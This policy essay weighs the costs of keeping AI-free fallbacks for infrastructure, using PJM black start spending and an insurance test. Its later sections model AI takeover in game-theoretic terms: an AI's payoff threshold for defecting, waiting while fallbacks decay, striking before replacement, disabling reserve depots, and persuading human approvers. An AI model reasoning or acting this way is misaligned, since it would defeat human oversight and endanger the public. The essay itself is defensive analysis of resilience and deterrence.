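Black start is one of the few fallbacks for which the yearly cost of staying ready is published. PJM, the largest regional power market in the United States, coordinates electricity for 67 million people, according to E&E News' *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025* (2026). It paid certain power stations $51 million to stay ready for a black start in 2025, down from $74 million the year before, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). Wholesale power cost $67 billion in total, so black start made up less than 0.1% of the bill, or about 76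 cents per person.

The payments cover equipment, training and fuel storage. Monitoring Analytics' *Annual Black Start Revenue Process* (2026) also lists a 10% incentive for some plants, rising to 20% for those with an assured fuel supply. The payments also fund some practice, because each plant must have passed a test within the previous 13 months, according to PJM's *Review of Black Start Formula and Cost Components*. But the $51 million excludes much of what a restart needs, such as the crews and control rooms that utilities pay for anyway.

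Even a modest budget like this can shrink without anyone deciding that the fallback matters less. Monitoring Analytics (2025) calculated that the owner of a typical 150-megawatt gas turbine with a diesel generator to start it received about $320,000 in fixed payments in 2024/25. The formula for these payments is based on an estimate of what a new power station would need to earn from PJM's capacity market, which has little to do with the cost of staying ready. PJM (2025) found that the formula would cut total payments by about 25% the next year, while using a five-year average would keep them almost level.

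Actual figures for lost output are harder to find, because companies usually report one total for everything an attack cost them. Norsk Hydro's total of roughly $90 million is probably the most useful figure. It includes extra labor and other expenses, so it is an upper limit on the cost of the lost output.

The size of the loss, measured in days of normal output, is:

output lost = (1 − retained capacity) × days on the fallback

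If Maersk kept 80% of its volume for ten days, it lost two normal days' worth. Without any fallback it would have lost ten, so the manual work saved eight.

There seems to be no real figure for the gains given up by keeping a fallback. Suppose a factory could save $10 million a year by letting an AI run everything and removing the manual controls, but only $8 million if it keeps them. The fallback then costs $2 million a year more than its budget shows. This cost may grow as AI improves, even if spending on parts and drills stays the same.

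### The insurance test

A fallback pays for itself, on average, if its yearly cost is below the yearly chance of needing it times the loss it prevents:

yearly cost < yearly chance of need × (loss without the fallback − loss with it)

The yearly cost is the standing cost plus the gains given up. Output lost while the fallback runs goes on the right-hand side, as part of the loss that remains even with a fallback.

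Suppose a country has a 0.5% chance each year of losing its AI systems in a way that calls for fallbacks, and that the fallbacks would then prevent $800 billion of damage. They are worth up to 0.005 × $800 billion, or $4 billion a year. For comparison, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world in 2024, and staff had to repair them by hand. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites estimates of about $13 billion for the total cost, which is about one-sixtieth of the $800 billion assumed here.

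Nobody knows the yearly chance of an AI defection to within a factor of ten, and the answer moves in proportion to it.

| Yearly chance of need | Justified yearly spending |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05% | $400 million |
| 0.5% | $4 billion |
| 5% | $40 billion |

A program that costs $300 million a year passes the test at all three values, and one that costs $50 billion fails at all three. For a program in between, such as one that costs $4 billion, the result depends mostly on what chance of defection one assumes.

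The uncertainty matters less if the fallback is also useful in other emergencies. Suppose the same equipment and staff would prevent the same loss after an ordinary cyberattack, and the chance of such an attack is 0.5% a year. Adding that to each row gives a total chance between 0.55% and 5.5%, so the justified spending ranges from $4.4 billion to $44 billion. The highest figure is now ten times the lowest instead of a hundred times, and the $4 billion program is justified across the whole range.

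It can also be easier to ask how likely the emergency must be to justify the fallback's cost. PJM's customers paid about $184 million a day for wholesale power in 2025. If a total blackout does a hundred times that much harm, a day without power costs $18.4 billion. Black start that shortened such a blackout by one day would be worth $51 million a year if the blackout happened once in 360 years. The hundredfold multiplier is a guess, but with a multiplier of ten, the $51 million budget would still pay for itself if the blackout happened once in 36 years.

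All of this assumes that the fallback works. A fallback with a 50% chance of working is worth half as much, and one that exists only on paper is worth nothing. But people sensibly pay more for insurance than their average loss, because one ruinous loss is worse than many small losses with the same total. For the same reason, a country might accept a fallback that narrowly fails the test.

### Absolute and relative needs

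A water company's need is absolute, meaning that it doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes elsewhere. Once staff can deliver the minimum service by hand, the fallback is good enough. The company can work out the cost and pay it, and will need to spend more only if the city grows.

How strong an army's fallback must be depends on its opponent's strength. Suppose two armies are equal and each would keep 30% of its strength without AI. If both lose their AI, they remain equal, but if only one does, its opponent is more than three times as strong. If AI then doubled the opponent's strength every four years while the fallback stayed the same, the army would have 15% of the opponent's strength after four years and 7.5% after eight. It would have to double its fallback every four years to stay at 30%.

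Civil fallbacks are easier to justify than military ones. A water utility's first spending does the most good because it takes people from no water to enough water, and a utility that stops there has already prevented most of the deaths. Hand-operated pumps are also useful after storms and ordinary cyberattacks. An army has no comparable point at which it can stop spending, and forgoing some of AI's benefits may make it more likely to lose a war.

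Both civil and military organizations can have relative needs, which depend on how capable their opponents are, and needs that are absolute or close to it. A water company has a relative need when it defends its network, because attackers with better AI require better defenders. It can sometimes make the need absolute by disconnecting the pumps from the network, so that it only has to deliver enough water. Some military needs are also close to absolute. An army that wants to hit a data center at a known address needs enough shells of sufficient range, and the number depends mainly on the building, at least until drones begin to defend it. A navy that has to cross an ocean without GPS only needs to navigate well enough for its ships to arrive, even if a rival navigates better.

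### Jackson's case that resilience wins races

Brian Jackson, a researcher at RAND, argued in July 2026 that countries should regard resilience to AI failures as a competitive strength. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents," which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend tightly on one another, whatever safety devices people add. If AI brings more such accidents, Jackson argues, the country that does best will be the one whose gains from AI most exceed the damage over time. He compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and living with it to the marathon that follows. The American and Chinese strategies he reviewed both mention AI risk, but neither treats managing it as a source of advantage.

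Jackson sketches four futures, from one where AI's benefits far exceed its costs to one where the reverse is true. He argues that in the middle two, where the costs are slightly below or slightly above the benefits, a country that gets advanced AI later but suffers 5% less damage can overtake the one that got it first.

His graphs are only illustrative, and this example uses invented numbers to show what the claim depends on. In it, AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the leader starts three years early.

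| Leader's yearly damage | Leader's net benefit | Follower's net benefit, with 5% less damage | When the follower overtakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | after about 6 years |
| 20 | 80 | 81 | after 243 years |

Jackson's argument is therefore strong if AI does nearly as much damage as good, but it weakens as the damage falls. It also has to pass the insurance test. In the first row, the follower avoids damage of 4.75 a year, so it would be worse off than the leader if resilience cost more than that.

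He recommends many resilience measures other than AI-free fallbacks, including better cybersecurity, limits on how fast AI agents can act, and closer monitoring of them. He also advises infrastructure operators to keep older or manual ways of working, though he admits these may be less efficient and "have real costs to maintain". For individuals, he suggests a separate bank account that their AI agent cannot access, which is probably one of the cheapest fallbacks proposed.

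Jackson sets aside the most extreme outcomes, including human extinction and a lead so large that nobody can catch up. His colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that believing in such a lead is itself dangerous because it drives countries into an all-out race. They too recommend resilience, but mainly for the industry and infrastructure that AI depends on, which is close to the opposite of preparing to do without AI.

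### The case for skipping the cost

The opposing view is that a country that pays for fallbacks will fall behind one that doesn't. Pete Hegseth's AI strategy for the American military, issued in January 2026, comes close to this position. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes him as writing that "Speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The Department of War memo (2026) gave each part of the military 30 days to choose at least three AI projects to speed up. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the military adopts new technology instead of how reliable the technology is.

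The memo is about moving fast in general, not about what fallbacks cost. Still, its reasoning has some force where needs are relative, and the gains given up probably matter more than the standing cost. Suppose one country integrates AI fully and grows by 10% a year, while another keeps enough old methods alive to limit its growth to 8%. After ten years the first is 20% larger. If the chance of a disaster that only the second country is ready for is 0.5% a year, there is a 95% chance that none happens in that decade, and the first country's choice would then look right.

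It might even be right on average. If the disaster destroyed the unprepared country's whole economy and did the prepared one no harm at all, the unprepared country's average size after ten years would still be 1.2 × 0.95, or 14% above its rival's. But if the yearly chance were 5%, it would be 28% below. The chance of defection is uncertain enough to allow either result, so this calculation cannot settle the argument. Averages also hide the difference between a country being poorer than its rival and being destroyed.

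The example assumes a fallback lowers growth by two percentage points. A fallback that leaves the main system unchanged may cost far less. PJM pays for black start without slowing any power station on an ordinary day, and a utility can keep hand-operated valves while an AI runs the pumps. A government that accepted Hegseth's reasoning for drones and targeting could still spend 76 cents per person on the ability to restart the grid.

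## Whether fallbacks stay credible as dependence deepens

A fallback can weaken even if nobody neglects it, because the economy around it keeps growing. Suppose the economy produces 100 units of goods and services a year today, and people working without AI could produce the same amount. AI systems then take over more of the work and output grows by 15% a year, while the fallback stays at 100 units.

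| Years from now | Normal output | Output on the fallback | Retained capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 5 | 201 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 405 | 100 | 25% |
| 20 | 1,637 | 100 | 6% |

If normal output grows 15% a year, a fallback that could at first supply all of it will supply about 25% after ten years, even if its staff, pumps and printed lists are as good as ever. Growth that fast would be extraordinary for a large economy. At 3% a year, the fallback would still supply 74%.

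### When a shrinking share matters

The falling share does not matter for an absolute need such as drinking water. If the country needs at least 50 units, a fallback that supplies 100 is enough in every row of the table. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control does not prove that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may still have margin.

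The minimum service that a fallback must provide can rise as people come to depend on services that only AI makes possible, such as close monitoring of very ill patients at home. If that minimum starts at 50 units and rises by 3% a year, a fallback with a capacity of 100 units will fall short after about 23 years. If the fallback also loses 5% of its capacity each year as staff retire and parts wear out, it will fall short in less than nine years.

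*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways people could lose economic power to AI. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a falling share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich, either because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on.

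A fallback sized to the minimum service can cope with relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, the 100 units in the table might not exist, because other buyers would have bought the diesel that runs the pumps and the land that grows the grain. A country that owns its emergency fuel and grain outright is safer than one that plans to buy them in an emergency.

The shrinking share also affects whether anyone would dare to use the fallback. Switching to it causes no loss of output at the start, but after ten years it cuts output by three-quarters for as long as the shutdown lasts. Leaders might refuse to accept that loss even if everyone would have enough to eat, and an AI defector could count on their refusal.

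### How a fallback might deter an AI

Gruetzemacher argues that a threat to shut AI down deters an AI system only if the threat is credible, and that it may not be credible if the shutdown would itself cause a catastrophe.

Fallbacks make a shutdown less costly, so leaders can order one on weaker evidence. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm and a shutdown would be certain to prevent it. If fallbacks cut the cost of the shutdown from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, the leaders' threshold for acting falls from a 50% chance of catastrophe to 10%.

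The second step concerns the AI. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at −20, and continued compliance at 10. If *q* is its chance of success, it does better by defecting when

100q − 20(1 − q) > 10

which means when *q* is above 25%.

A fallback connects the two steps by lowering *q*, how sure leaders must be before they order a shutdown. Suppose a shutdown, once ordered, stops the AI 90% of the time. In an unprepared country, leaders need to be 50% sure and give the order in time in 60% of cases. In a prepared country, they need to be only 10% sure and give it in time in 90% of cases. The AI's chance of success is then 46% against the unprepared country and 19% against the prepared one, so it would defect against the first and comply with the second.

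### The patient defector, and other ways deterrence can fail

An AI system that expects the fallback to decay can wait, because it loses nothing by behaving well while the fallback's operators retire and the economy grows. Christiano expected people to drift toward a correlated automation failure in the same way. If the cost of a shutdown grows by 15% a year from $1 trillion, it reaches about $4 trillion in ten years. The probability of catastrophe at which leaders would order a shutdown then rises from 10% to 40%, unless the harm from a catastrophe grows as well.

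Waiting is less attractive to a system that expects its developer to replace it. Suppose an AI would have a 15% chance of success if it turned on its users today and a 60% chance in five years, but its developer has a 30% chance of replacing it each year. The AI has a 17% chance of lasting five years, so waiting would lower its overall chance of success from 15% to 10%.

However, Gruetzemacher warns that AI systems that know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks. If the prospect of replacement reduces the value of compliance from 10 to −10, the AI in the example needs only an 8% chance of success to defect, so it would attack now, when its chance is 15%. People would still be better off facing this attack than one launched after the fallback had decayed, because they would have an 85% chance of stopping it. None of this helps if the AI expects its successor to share its goals,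 since it could then leave the takeover to the successor.

An AI that turned on its users could attack the fallback first if it knew where to find it. A secret fallback avoids that problem but deters nobody. Britain compromises with its nuclear submarines by making it known that at least one is always at sea while keeping its location secret. A government could likewise publish the size of its fuel reserve and the results of its drills, but keep the locations and code words only on paper.

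Spreading the reserve out helps too. If an AI had a 90% chance of disabling each of 20 depots, independently, its chance of disabling all 20 would be 12%. The first attack on a depot would also warn leaders who need only modest evidence to act.

Some systems may not weigh consequences in this way. Gruetzemacher limits the deterrence argument to AI systems that deliberately work against people, so it doesn't cover a faulty update or many agents interacting too fast for anyone to follow. A deliberate defector may also misjudge its chances of success. If it believes they are 40% when they are 19%, it will attack and probably fail, but it could do a lot of damage first.

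No experiment seems to have tested whether AI models behave better when they believe that people could manage without them. Researchers could run one in a simulation by varying what they tell the model about the fallbacks, although a capable model might recognize the test. Without such evidence, a country should justify its fallbacks by the harm they would prevent and treat deterrence as a possible extra.

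### Would any of this matter against a superintelligence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who have long warned about advanced AI, think no human-run defense would be reliable against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking. If they are right, testing a fallback such as a water company's diesel pump would make little difference against such an AI.

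*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives speed as one reason a machine could outthink people. It estimates that working out whether a brain cell fires probably wouldn't take much more than a thousand transistor flips in a row. A chip that flips a billion times a second can do a thousand flips in a millionth of a second, while a brain cell's signal lasts about a thousandth of a second. A machine built this way might therefore think 1,000 times as fast as a person and fit almost three years of thought into a day. This is an estimate of what hardware would permit, and no existing AI system works this way.

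The other reason is that people cannot list attacks they cannot imagine. An essay on the SSC Podcast (2025) uses the common example of a chimpanzee that feels safe from humans in a tree because it cannot conceive of ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. People's list of physical limits might contain similar mistakes.

Several researchers at RAND disagree. Geist and Moon (2025), in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, look for limits that bind any computer, however intelligent. Gruetzemacher builds on their work and argues that people do not need to outsmart a superintelligence if they can design systems around constraints it cannot get past. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, group these constraints under computation, information and the manipulation of the physical world. They present their view as a hypothesis and claim only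 that safeguards could make an attack slower, more expensive and easier to detect, not that a perfect defense is possible.

In their example, an AI tries to intercept a secret message. As the assumed AI becomes more capable, the defenders take their keys offline, shield their equipment so that no radio signals escape, switch to encryption that should withstand quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

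The one-time pad is the clearest case of a limit that intelligence cannot overcome. Suppose an official wants to radio the number 4729 to a pumping station, and she and the station both have the random key 3815 on paper. She adds the two numbers digit by digit, dropping the tens, and broadcasts 7534. The station subtracts the key the same way to recover the message. An eavesdropper without the key learns only the message's length, because each of the 10,000 possible messages would produce 7534 under exactly one of the 10,000 equally likely keys.

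But this proof covers only the secrecy of the message. The AI could still jam the broadcast, find a copy of the key or persuade someone to reveal it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and that a failed attempt may expose the AI, especially if several people have to approve an action. If an AI has a 30% chance of persuading any one person, and five people decide independently, its chance of persuading all five is about 1 in 400. But if the same forged emergency would convince either all of them or none, the chance is still 30%.

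*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND work, considers these chains of people the most promising part of that work, though it doubts that they would make an AI's success vanishingly unlikely. It is more critical of the technical safeguards, arguing that a superintelligence should be able to cross an air gap because Stuxnet, malicious software made by people, already did. Hardening infrastructure also takes years, which may be too long if AI improves quickly. The commentary also describes an AI that kills 1% of the world's population and frightens the rest into submission, which diesel pumps and grain stores would not prevent.

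Limits on prediction help the defenders a little. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow quickly, uncertainty at the scale of atoms can make large-scale motion unpredictable at any level of intelligence. An AI planning a takeover therefore could not foresee everything, but it might not need to, since a strong chess player beats a weak one without predicting each move.

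The two sides are partly talking about different opponents. The RAND approach is more convincing for an AI that can find software flaws and argue well but still needs power stations and human workers, because a valve that only a hand can turn does block a remote attack. Neither side has evidence about a mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast and invents new science. The chimpanzee argument is hard to answer in that case, but it is also hard to test, because any safeguard could fail to something nobody has imagined. A planner can allow for this by discounting the value of a fallback. If there is a 40% chance that a defector would be beyond any human defense, the fallback has 60% of the value it would otherwise have, which may still be a lot.

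Planners should at least assume the right kind of attacker. Gruetzemacher calls it unacceptable to design protections for critical infrastructure around human adversaries alone.

### Why organizations let fallbacks go

A company that cuts its fallback saves money immediately and notices no difference until an emergency. If it trims capacity by 7% a year, it has less than half left after ten years. If the economy grows by 15% a year over the same period, capacity relative to the size of the economy falls to 12% of its starting level, compared with 25% if the company had made no cuts.

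Kulveit and colleagues describe a broader process that they call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, without any AI planning it. They argue that these institutions serve people largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over the work, the institutions have less reason to serve them. Several of the pressures they identify would also wear away fallbacks:

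- Companies that insist on strict human oversight may become uncompetitive and lose business to companies that don't.
- People stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, so a utility may run short of recruits who can operate its equipment by hand years before it automates their jobs.
- Employers have to follow many rules and pay taxes when they hire people, and far fewer when they use AI.
- Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on persuading governments and the public to allow more of it.

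A working fallback slows this process in one respect. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI becomes permanent disempowerment only once people have lost every realistic way of taking them back. Keeping staff who can run the waterworks without AI preserves one such way. But these staff are idle on an ordinary day, so they do not restore the everyday influence that comes from being needed.

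Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on incentives, not measurements, and the process they describe may stop partway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, or a serious accident frightened customers, companies might rebuild what they had cut. Jackson sees a competitive advantage in resilience, but it would reward companies much more for preparing for accidents, which happen from time to time, than for preparing for an AI system that behaves perfectly until it turns on its users.

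A fallback can undermine itself by making people feel safe. Suppose a hospital group would lose 100 if its AI failed, and a fallback reduces that loss to 40. The managers feel reassured and give the AI twice as much work without enlarging the fallback.

| Situation | Loss if the AI fails |
| --- | --- |
| Original reliance, no fallback | 100 |
| Original reliance, with the fallback | 40 |
| Double reliance, with the same fallback | 140 |
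| Double reliance, and the fallback turns out to be fictional | 200 |

The group that built a working fallback and then relied more on AI ends up worse off than if it had done neither. Managers could avoid this by requiring a successful drill of the fallback at the planned level of reliance before they give the AI more work.

### Signs that a fallback is still real

Outsiders can learn more from what an organization does than from its plans, which may describe staff and equipment that it no longer pays for. There seem to be no published results from a utility that has run for days with all its AI switched off. An inspector who wanted to know whether a fallback was still real could look for the following:

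- The organization holds unannounced drills with the AI switched off, including at night. Somebody picks the dates with dice and keeps them on paper, so that the AI cannot prepare.
- In some drills, staff treat the AI as hostile and avoid every screen and telephone it could reach.
- The drills measure output against the minimum service, and the organization reports the ones that fail. A program that never finds a fault is probably too easy.
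- Some of the people who pass were hired after the AI arrived. If only the veterans can do the work, the fallback will end when they retire.
- The organization uses its spare parts and emergency fuel and then reorders them.
- A manager has switched the AI off on her own authority in the past year, and it did not hurt her career.
- The organization has turned down or delayed some use of AI because the fallback could not cover it.

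The last sign is the hardest to fake, because it costs money on an ordinary day.

Even a good drill record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a fallback passes ten drills in a row, an inspector can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 26% of the time. A utility with 60 similar pumping stations could get stronger evidence by testing a different one each week. If all 60 passed, after about 14 months the inspector could conclude with the same confidence that the failure rate was below 5%, provided that the fallbacks tested first had not deteriorated in the meantime.
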